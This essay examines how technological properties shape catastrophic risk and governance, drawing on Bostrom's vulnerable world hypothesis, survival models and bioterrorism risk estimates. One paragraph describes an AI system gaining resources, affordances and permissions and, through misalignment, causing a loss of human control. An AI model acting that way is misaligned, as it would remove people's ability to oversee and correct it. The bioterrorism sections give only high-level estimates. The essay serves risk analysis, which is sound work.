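# How the Properties of a Technology Shape Its Risks and the Governance It Needs

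## Technological affordances and the idea of a vulnerable world

Technologies differ in how much they cost to use, which materials they need, how fast they act and how visible their use is. These are structural properties, meaning that they belong to the technology itself, whoever uses it. They help determine who can do harm with a technology and how, and therefore which laws, inspections or institutions might prevent it. For example, a government can monitor a uranium enrichment plant much more easily than it can monitor every laptop. People in arms control, biosecurity, climate policy, computer security and AI policy work on this relationship, mostly with little contact between fields. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the extreme case and asked whether some future technology could have properties so unfavourable that it would devastate civilisation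 by default.

### If the bomb had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Nobody knew then that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way. No such device can work, but his thought experiment, "easy nukes", changes one fact of physics and keeps the people and institutions of the time, so that readers can check which of the measures that limited nuclear weapons would still have had any effect.

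Szilard's first instinct in the story is secrecy, as it was in life, when he asked physicist friends not to publish on chain reactions. With easy nukes, few colleagues will comply if he gives no reason, and giving the reason spreads the dangerous idea. Even if his friends stayed silent, ordinary progress in physics would soon bring the idea within reach of any inventive science student. Secrecy failed in real history too, when spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb in 1949. Bostrom thinks the Soviets would have managed without them within another year or two. But that leak armed only one more state. The Soviet Union still had to produce the fissile material, which a private citizen with the same documents could not have done.

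Suppose next that Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. (Their actual letter to Roosevelt helped to start the Manhattan Project.) The government cannot explain the ban in detail without revealing the secret, so it has to close every university physics department without saying why. The ban makes it obvious that there is something to find, and the dismissed students and staff try to guess what it is. Some guess correctly, and some of those tell colleagues to show that they know. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret on principle. Laboratory employees accidentally reveal details, spies pass the secret to other countries, and foreign physicists, whom the ban never covered, discover it independently.

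The remaining option is to control materials, which real nonproliferation efforts have relied on most. Here the materials are glass, metal and sources of electric current. Metal could not be controlled, since hardly anything in a modern economy works without it. A government could stop glass production and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain for a long time, and some people would hide batteries before the police could seize them. Bostrom supposes that the political will for such measures would appear after nuclear explosions in a few cities. Enforcement, as he describes it, would require paid informants, frequent raids on private homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for possession. In this scenario, which he calls optimistic, people would leave the cities and live without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear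 weapons until nobody can put a bomb together any more, but the knowledge survives and could be used by the next society that learns to make sheet glass.

In the actual world, seventy-three years after Hiroshima, nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group had ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit. The counterfactual suggests that those efforts worked in large part because nuclear weapons require a rare, hard-to-make material that can be tracked. Without that requirement, the same treaties could have had very little effect. The threat of punishment would not have been enough either, since a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves.

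### Affordances, real and perceived

The concept of an affordance, from psychology, helps to state what changed between the two histories. An affordance is what a technology makes possible for a given actor, for good or ill. The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), made up the noun to name what an environment offers an animal. His first example is the ground, which affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure those four properties in standard units, but not the support, which also depends on the animal's size and weight. Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer." The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse, and a ledge at the right height for a child to sit on is too low for an adult.

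The same holds for technologies. A quantity of plutonium has the same properties, such as mass and half-life, no matter who holds it, but it affords a state with weapons designers and a test site something very different from what it affords a thief. How dangerous a technology is therefore depends on who uses it and what else they have available. In the easy nukes scenario, only one property changes, the list of ingredients, but the alarming result is a change in affordances, as millions of people who could never have built a bomb now can.

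In *Affordances and Design*, Donald Norman added a distinction between what an object allows and what its user notices it allows. Norman had brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988 and later regretted not having written "perceived affordance", since designers mostly care about whether people can see that an action is possible. For Gibson, affordances exist whether or not anyone sees them. Norman observes that some have yet to be discovered and that some are dangerous.

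This distinction helps sort the measures in the easy nukes story. Secrecy and research bans affect perception. They are meant to keep people from noticing what glass, metal and a battery allow, but the possibility remains, so one leak or independent discovery undoes them. Control of materials removes the real affordance from most actors, and it keeps working even when everybody knows how a bomb works in principle. Publicity makes the affordance more widely perceived. Bostrom notes that after a single attack the destructive use would become a "culturally salient affordance" everywhere, so that people who would never have thought of it themselves would have it in mind.

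The concept of affordances also explains dual use, the condition of having both beneficial or civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Gibson remarks that a stone can be a missile and also a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer. None of these uses excludes the others, so nobody has to decide which kind of thing the stone really is. On this view dual use is the normal state of objects, and a regulator learns very little from hearing that a technology is dual-use. It matters far more whether anyone can remove the harmful use and keep the useful one. Nobody can do this with glass in the easy nukes story, because keeping glass out of weapons would mean giving up windows too.

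*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences and calls both inherently dual-use. A model that helps with drug design, for example, may also help someone automate cyberattacks or design a pathogen. Yet fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Two dual-use technologies can therefore differ considerably in what a government is able to control.

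In AI policy, the actor that has affordances may also be the AI system itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which a sufficiently capable future system has, or could acquire, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of human control. A catalyst then triggers that loss, either a malfunction or misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If this account is right, the company that deploys a system has an option that makers of other technologies mostly lack. It can limit what the system is able to do by withholding access to money, networks or machinery, without changing the model itself.

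### From science to safeguards

In the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) links these ideas in a chain. New science enables new technologies, which bring new affordances. These create risks, and the risks inform how to mitigate them. A change early in the chain may alter everything after it. For nuclear weapons, the physics of fission made the bomb possible, and the bomb gave a few industrial states the power to destroy cities. That power created the dangers of an arms race and of more states joining it, which led to treaties and controls on fissile material.

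Kembery uses as a motto a remark by Emilio Segrè, a physicist who worked on the bomb. Segrè said that all the committees and plans "would have come to naught" if a few nuclear cross sections, which measure how likely a nucleus is to react with an incoming particle, had differed by a factor of two. He meant that the bomb might not have worked, whereas Bostrom imagines a bomb that works too easily. Both points depend on the fact that nobody chose the decisive numbers and the planners did not know them when they started. Kembery concludes that decision-makers who think they are dealing with one type of bomb may soon find that they have another.

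Kembery's main case is AI. Governments and companies have built many of their safeguards on the assumption that dangerous capabilities need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. While that assumption holds, compute serves as a control point, a scarce input that can be restricted to limit access, because few firms can afford it and large data centres are hard to hide. Kembery lists developments that would weaken the assumption, including small models that match larger ones, training spread over many sites, and open-weight models that anyone can download and run. A rule that applies only above a certain quantity of compute would then miss models that are just as dangerous, even if no one had repealed or broken it.

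Some writers on AI regulation think the chain misleads even if one updates its links carefully. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects to regulation that identifies possible harms, estimates their likelihood and severity, and applies controls in proportion. This approach assumes that regulators can list the risks in advance, that causes stay stable enough for prediction, and that a rule acts on the system from outside without changing how it behaves. The paper argues that in open systems full of people responding to incentives, all three assumptions fail, and risk "is not a static property of artefacts." *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects more concretely to the European Union's AI Act, which classifies systems by intended use before deployment and singles out powerful models largely by compute. It argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, fit this scheme badly.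 Responsibility for an agent's conduct is divided among many parties, and authorities may lack the capacity to monitor what agents do.

The objection about feedback is a good one, and the easy nukes story illustrates it. The ban on nuclear physics changes the system it regulates by leaving many physicists idle with a puzzle, which they then solve. The chain is still useful for working out which link has changed when a safeguard stops working. It is much less useful for deriving safeguards from a description of a machine, because the people who use, sell and regulate the machine keep changing its affordances.

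### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and most draws so far have been white. Grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings, and nuclear weapons turned out to be grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful about what comes out.

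The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form it is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

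- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot reliably detect and stop an individual or small group before it carries out a destructive act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems or protects global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
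- Diverse motivations. Many actors, individuals as well as states, act to a substantial degree from perceived self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

A disaster counts as civilisational devastation if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of everyone alive (more than a billion people today), or as cutting world GDP by more than half for longer than a decade. Bostrom sets this threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as intensive surveillance or much stronger world government. He thinks many people who dislike those remedies would accept them to avoid losses on this scale. He also mentions a separate version of the hypothesis that concerns only extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

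He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, each of which gets a fuller treatment later.

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-motivated people suffice to bring devastation.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so, as when a nuclear first strike looks safe for the side that launches it.
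- In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many actors have incentives to do slight harm that adds up to devastation, as in a far worse version of global warming.
- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident.

The definitions of the first three types of vulnerability all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. So Bostrom is describing a bad fit between a technology and a political order, not technologies that would be dangerous in any world. A vulnerability can therefore close if someone finds an affordable protection or the dangerous capability is lost. The world can also become stable while the danger remains, if institutions change enough to keep it from causing a catastrophe. Bostrom says the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

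Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test. It sets no date, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it, and past inventions give only weak evidence about kinds of technology that nobody has reached yet. It is also broad, because he counts ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies. His easy nukes story gives it some support by showing that, for all anyone knew in 1933, nuclear weapons could have been much easier to build. But because he stipulates the device, the story cannot show how often nature makes such devices possible. Institutions might also change as the danger grew, since losing a city or two would presumably change what voters tolerate. The hypothesis allows for this in its "unless" clause, but it is much less clear whether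 the change would come in time and whether people could bear to live with it.

Bostrom finds one fault in his urn metaphor. The colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise, so people can only draw or stop drawing. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, and tying some together with elastic bands so that pulling on one drags out others. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once. The study of structural properties depends on the first of these changes. Cost, inputs and visibility correspond to textures, and studying them is useful only if they carry some information about how much harm a technology will do and who could stop it.

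### How much the properties decide

The claim that a technology's properties shape the governance it needs can be very strong, meaning that anyone who knows the properties can work out the governance, or very weak, meaning that properties are one influence among many. Scholars of technology have long debated this, and they call the strong end technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change along paths that human choices hardly alter.

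The political theorist Langdon Winner took a position between these in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", and answered yes. Winner argued that some technologies strictly require certain political arrangements, while others are merely strongly compatible with them. He also asked whether those arrangements are internal to the working of the technology or extend to the society around it. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999), a critical comment on the essay, gives nuclear energy as Winner's example of a requirement that is both strict and internal, and reports his view that a society cannot choose nuclear plants and keep democratic forms. That broad claim looks wrong, since France and Sweden have run nuclear plants for decades while continuing to hold elections. It is more plausible that the plant itself needs guards, strict procedures and a clear line of command, whatever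 the country's constitution. Winner's second distinction also helps explain why easy nukes would be so bad. The requirement for tight control would extend to the whole society, because the dangerous material is in every house.

Winner's most famous example was a set of bridges on Long Island. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks around New York from the 1920s, put some two hundred low overpasses across his parkways there. Buses could not pass under them, and according to Winner, Moses intended this to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach. Scholars have often retold the story as proof that a physical structure can enforce a prejudice for decades. Joerges traced it to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and the other with a regional planner who recalled buying a yardstick and measuring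 a bridge.

The story did not hold up, because parkways across the United States already prohibited buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, with apparently a single exception, the road to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have let buses on even if he had wanted to. Ordinary roads and a railway also ran out to Long Island, and raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for traffic that the law kept off anyway. Joerges does not defend Moses in general, and reports that he vetoed a rail branch to the beach. But a rule kept the buses off, and commentators attributed this to the bridges. The same mistake is easy to make with weapons and software, where a restriction that seems to come from the technology may come from a licence or a treaty that someone could change.

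Joerges summarises two critics who went further, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. Latour located the power of things in their connections with other things and people. A heavy automatic door, for example, discriminates against the very old, furniture removers, and even a millionaire carrying boxes. Gibson made a similar point about ledges and children. Woolgar objected that stories like the one about the bridges treat the effect of a technology as a settled fact, when the effect is exactly what people disagree about. The bridges show that this is a fair warning, but it goes too far as a general theory, because a tall bus does not fit under a low bridge, whatever people say about the bridge.

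Hardly anyone now defends determinism by name. Clive Lawson describes its rejection as one of the few points of agreement in the recent literature on technology, and suspects that the agreement hides a problem in how scholars treat technology. People can still reason like determinists, however. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians, who have mostly ignored the debate, can slip into tacitly deterministic explanations. Policy writing about dangerous technologies runs the same risk whenever it goes straight from "this is cheap and easy to copy" to "only total surveillance will do".

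Part of the determinist's case holds at larger scales. People have wide choice in how they design one road or one statute, but less over decades and among rival states, because a state that turns down a decisive weapon or a much cheaper source of power may lose ground to one that accepts it. Even then, the timing isn't fixed. Bostrom points out that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive eventually, it can matter a great deal which arrives first.

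A technology's properties may constrain how people respond to it without dictating their response. They rule out some measures and make others easy or extremely difficult, but people still have to choose among those that remain. The real history of the bomb is better evidence on this point than the imaginary one. After 1945, many Manhattan Project scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, and the scarcity of fissile material gave an international authority something it could control. Governments chose an arms race instead, which at its peak produced 70,000 warheads. Later, although the physics had not changed, they agreed on treaties that helped to keep the number of nuclear states down to nine. The bomb's properties still limited the choices governments faced. No government had to consider confiscating common materials such as window glass, and none could have eliminated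 the idea of the bomb by destroying the research papers.

The table pairs each property with the risk it tends to produce and the response people most often propose. Several pairings are weaker than they look in the table.

| Property | Risk | Typical intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Great destructive power that is cheap and easy to use | A few ill-motivated people can bring devastation (Type-1) | Preventive policing; limits on access |
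| Dependence on tacit knowledge and organisation | Small groups become dangerous once tools or advice replace hands-on skill | Staff screening; care over training and publication |
| Need for scarce inputs | Anyone who obtains the input can go on to cause harm | Licences and monitoring at a control point |
| Offence-defence balance that favours attack | Defenders fall behind even when they spend heavily | Investment in defence; early sharing of fixes |
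| Advantage to whoever moves first | Fear or ambition pushes powerful actors to strike or race (Type-2a) | Forces that survive a first strike; agreements between rivals |
| Low distinguishability and deep integration | States can hide violations behind civilian use | Inspections; limits on things inspectors can count |
| Private gain with a small shared cost | Very many slight harms add up to devastation (Type-2b) | Taxes, common standards, treaties, cleaner substitutes |
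| Hidden or irreversible effects | An accident that nobody can undo (Type-0) | Risk assessment; testing in stages |
| Short diffusion lag | Small groups get the capability before protection exists | Differential technological development |

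## When many people can cause mass destruction

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction is easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to cause devastation. The danger depends on how many people have the capability, how likely each of them is to use it, and how much each use destroys. These people need not be powerful or know of one another. In the easy nukes story, ruining civilisation takes hundreds of bombs in hundreds of cities, and one person could hardly build and place them all without getting caught. But Bostrom points out that hundreds of people acting separately would have the same effect if each destroyed one city.

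Bostrom expects hundreds because of the law of large numbers. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, a plan for extortion or a wish to see what happens. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to do it regardless of any threat, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

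### How ease trades against destructiveness

Bostrom varies the easy nukes story to find the threshold for civilisational vulnerability. With "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world is plainly vulnerable. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks this scenario might not meet the threshold, because most cities would probably survive, although a well-resourced group such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995, or al-Qaeda in 2001, would become considerably more dangerous.

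In "moderately easy bio-doom", five people still need a year of work, but they produce a biological agent instead of a bomb, and a single release kills billions. Only one group has to succeed, so Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years.

His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population. A weapon that kills a million people would have to be used about 1,200 times to reach it, and one that kills a hundred million about twelve times. A moderately destructive technology can therefore reach the threshold if it is extremely easy to make, while an extremely destructive one need only be moderately easy. A regulator who looks only at difficulty would treat the moderately easy bomb and the moderately easy pathogen alike, since either would take the same team a year to make.

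### A model of survival

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses a simple model of the case where one success is enough. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, first built the model to estimate how long technological civilisations last.

Suppose that E people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. A single person leaves civilisation standing for a year with probability 1 − P. If the E people act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and the probability that civilisation survives y years is

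S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median lifetime is the value of y at which this probability equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so

median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The result depends only on the product of E and P, which is roughly the chance of disaster per year.

| People able to end civilisation (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Median lifetime |
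|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 350 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 23 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | about 3.8 years |

The first row could describe two leaders who each control a large nuclear arsenal. Each person in the last row is a thousandth as dangerous as either leader, but there are 90,000 times as many people, so the total yearly risk is about 90 times as high.

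The figure of 180,000 comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, where Sotos counted authors as a stand-in for people with the necessary skills. With publication data for E and more optimistic values of P, the model still gave a median survival time for human civilisation of decades to centuries.

Sotos also offered the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many. In the model, half of all civilisations survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10^24 survives eighty. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) had already proposed that any species able to travel in space soon decodes its own genetics, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

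### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that everyone has the same P is mostly harmless. Sotos shows that as long as nobody's P exceeds about 0.1, someone with six times the usual P counts as six people. The paper applies this to a superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at nearly everything. If it had a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, it would count as 50,000 people with a P of one in a million. Sotos concludes that such a machine would matter little, since so many humans will be able to do the same thing. That conclusion holds only if E, the number of capable people, is already very large. In a world with 3,000 capable people, adding the machine would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

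Whether attempts are independent matters more. Heavy media coverage of a new virus, for example, might prompt several people to try at once. If attempts bunch together but their average number stays the same, more years pass with no attempt, so the median lifetime gets longer when a single success is enough. For weapons that destroy one city at a time, bunching could make things worse, because a wave of attacks leaves governments no time to react.

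Shared uncertainty about P has a similar effect. Suppose E is 180,000, and P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. In the first case civilisation almost certainly ends within a century, and in the second it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the century, so the overall chance of survival is about half. Putting the average of the two P values into the formula gives a chance of only about 0.01 per cent. The very short lifetimes in the table therefore depend on being confident that P isn't much lower.

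The model also has no separate term for failed attempts. P is the probability that a capable person ends civilisation, so using the share of people who would try as P assumes that every attempt succeeds. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, avoids this by estimating the stages separately, for the narrower threat of an epidemic that one person or a very small group deliberately starts. The estimates cover the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

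Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, there are about 89,000 capable people and a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of such an epidemic, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. In Sotos's model, the same number of people with a P of one in a million would give a chance of about 8.5 per cent, more than fifty times as high. The epidemic in Righetti's central estimate also kills 2.5 million people, hundreds of times fewer than civilisational devastation would.

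The model is probably too optimistic because it holds E constant. Sotos expects E to grow quickly as software and biological tools improve. If E started at 3,000 and doubled every ten years, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to about 41. Better defences would lengthen it by lowering P.

Publication is a poor proxy for capability. Author lists include many people who contributed statistics, samples or supervision, and a paper doesn't show that its authors have the tacit knowledge to do something different and harder. Meanwhile, people in companies and secret state programmes may publish nothing. A more serious problem is that the formula counts only people who know how to collapse civilisation, and nobody has shown that a microbe capable of this can exist. Sotos treats its existence as a reasonable hypothesis, but if no such microbe can exist, E is zero for this technology. With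 180,000 people and a P of one in a million, ten uneventful years would have only about a one in six chance of occurring, so each uneventful decade is some evidence against that pair of numbers.

### How many people would try

Very few people want mass death, which is the most common objection to alarming estimates of Type-1 risk. Righetti notes that the United States has 5 to 8 homicides per 100,000 people each year, and that wanting to kill hundreds of thousands indiscriminately is far rarer. Most terrorists want attention or political gains, which are much easier to pursue through bombings and assassinations. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

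But lone attackers have fewer allies to worry about. Righetti lists doomsday cults, eco-terrorism and extreme anti-natalism (the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence) among the ideologies that might motivate such an attack. Novelty could attract some attackers and deter others. Almost all the experts interviewed for the study thought the motive was exceptionally rare at present, but several still considered an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

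The historical record can't show whether bioterrorism has been rare because few people wanted to attack or because those who did lacked the ability, since either would result in few attacks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits, and holds that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. But this is an assertion about people who have mostly left no trace. Righetti's reference class for science and engineering graduates also has very little evidence behind it, with about two comparable cases in thirty years.

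Righetti estimates that each year about 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with a doctorate would try to make a virus for an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million other people. Sotos, by contrast, thinks one in a million is probably too low for P, even though P counts only successes. They disagree mostly about motives and success rates, and much less about how many people have the skills.

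E and P can also rise together. Righetti considers a case in which AI systems enable a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make such a virus and help attackers to plan. The number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1.0 per cent. The risk grows by a smaller factor than the number of people because most of the newcomers have little laboratory training and, on these estimates, are less likely to try, although the estimates also double the share of them who would. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the figures, and their median estimates were lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

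### Weak actors and powerful ones

A state laboratory is much more likely to carry a plan through than a student working alone. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built this difference into a model of biological attacks. An actor in the model must complete a chain of independent steps between forming the intention and releasing the agent. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve as the actor's power increases. It is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power is distributed according to a power law, with very many weak actors and a handful of extremely powerful ones.

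In this model, an attack that requires many steps probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Suppose, for illustration, that ten powerful actors and 100,000 weak actors all attempt an attack, and that each powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance of passing any given step, while each weak actor has a 10 per cent chance. With six steps, we would expect about five powerful actors to succeed and only 0.1 weak ones. With three steps, we would expect about seven powerful actors and 100 weak ones to succeed. Removing three steps therefore helps the weak actors far more than the powerful ones, about half of whom would have succeeded anyway.

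This helps explain a disagreement about priorities. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni quotes Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who warn that the attention to lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors and favors concentrating on keeping the means from them. The first view fits if many hard steps remain and the second if technology has removed most of them, so much of the disagreement is about how fast the steps are disappearing.

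When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who gets through. Governments should therefore find that step and make sure no new tool or service lets people skip it. Adding a little paperwork to a step nearly everyone can pass will achieve much less.

### Deterrence, motives and screening

The number of remaining steps also affects whether threats of punishment can work. A state that releases a pathogen has leaders, territory and an economy that others can strike, so while the steps are hard, the most likely attackers have a lot to lose. Once weak actors can succeed, some potential attackers have much less to lose. A government can deter an extortionist, who hopes to live and spend the money, but not someone who expects to die and accepts it. Bostrom therefore considers deterrence inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the police were certain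 to catch every perpetrator. Punishment still reduces P by deterring people who fear it, but it doesn't stop the rest, and more of them become able to attack as access expands.

Bostrom expects little from the seemingly more direct approach of changing people's motives. If one willing person is enough to cause mass destruction, he thinks reducing the number of such people helps only if it reaches zero. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

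This estimate comes from a log-uniform prior, a starting assumption that gives each tenfold range the same probability. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be. If it lets an average individual kill at least a million people, Bostrom treats death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore just as uncertain, and could be one or thousands.

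Suppose the residual has 8,000 members with access to the technology. Devastation follows if the technology requires 8,000 attackers or fewer, and the range from 1 to 8,000 covers about 3.9 tenfold steps. Halving the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the technology requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, a range of 0.3 tenfold steps. The risk therefore falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8 per cent.

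In Sotos's formula, by contrast, halving P doubles the median lifetime. The two results are compatible because Bostrom asks whether the residual is large enough to bring devastation at all, while Sotos asks how long it takes until one person succeeds. With 3,000 capable people and a P of one in a million, halving P cuts the risk over fifty years from 14 to 7 per cent. With 180,000 people, halving P still leaves the risk at about 99 per cent. Bostrom's low figure is therefore a fair warning about technologies that have already spread widely, but it understates how far better motives can reduce the risk while few people have access.

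Bostrom himself makes an exception for this early period. A dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment and expertise, so for some years only people in a particular type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk, because the authorities would have to judge thousands of identifiable people instead of billions of strangers. This would give governments time to prepare other protections before the technology becomes easy to use.

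The United States already does some of this. Vetting has become more important there since the anthrax letters of 2001. Institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of staff with access, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom names two weaknesses. There is no global coordination, so someone with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer rules. The checks also focus on access to biological materials, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

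Screening people also becomes harder as a capability spreads. When multiplied together, Righetti's central estimates imply that laboratory biologists with doctorates would account for roughly two thirds of the expected attempts by capable people if AI provides no further assistance, but less than a fifth in the scenario where it does. Most of the others would be science and engineering graduates, who have no common employer or licence through which a government could vet them.

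## Skill and organisation as barriers to misuse

The number of capable people in Sotos's model depends on what someone needs besides published science and the right materials. It is probably much lower than the millions who could read the science and buy the materials, because well-funded teams in past weapons programmes often failed or took years longer than they expected, even with good documents and suitable equipment.

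The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that someone can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions don't fully convey. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write down how they do it, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions.

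### From a known design to a working bomb

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood the atomic bomb well enough to predict roughly how powerful it would be. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, because the rest would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical problems the physicists had underestimated. For example, they had expected to buy one key component from the army or navy, but nothing in service was suitable, so they had to design it themselves.

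Copying the bomb was hard too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. As Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers then simply tried to reproduce it. Even with top priority from Stalin, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but it also took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design. Lack of skill was not the only cause of these delays, since both countries also had to produce plutonium.

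People can get a long way in designing a weapon from documents alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them for a credible design, using only unclassified sources. They produced one, but the laboratory didn't ask them to make the parts, the work that had required most of the people at Los Alamos.

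MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models, some with a million lines of code, had not replaced human judgement, and in 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Because skills die out when nobody practises them, a country that wanted the bomb after perhaps two generations without design or production would partly have to reinvent it. On this account, people can lose the ability to use a technology even if, as in Bostrom's urn metaphor, they cannot uninvent it.

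The two sociologists qualify this argument. People working in later programmes know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. Engineers can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons. And someone who wants only a crude device might find a shorter route, which matters a great deal for terrorism because a terrorist doesn't need the reliability that an air force demands.

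### What biological weapons programmes had to learn

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that the main barrier to making biological weapons is knowledge, and that civilian expertise doesn't transfer easily to weapons work. Policymakers have often concluded that these weapons must be easy to make because most equipment and materials for biology have civilian uses and are sold on the open market. She argues that they misapplied a way of thinking developed for nuclear weapons, which require scarce fissile material as well as skill.

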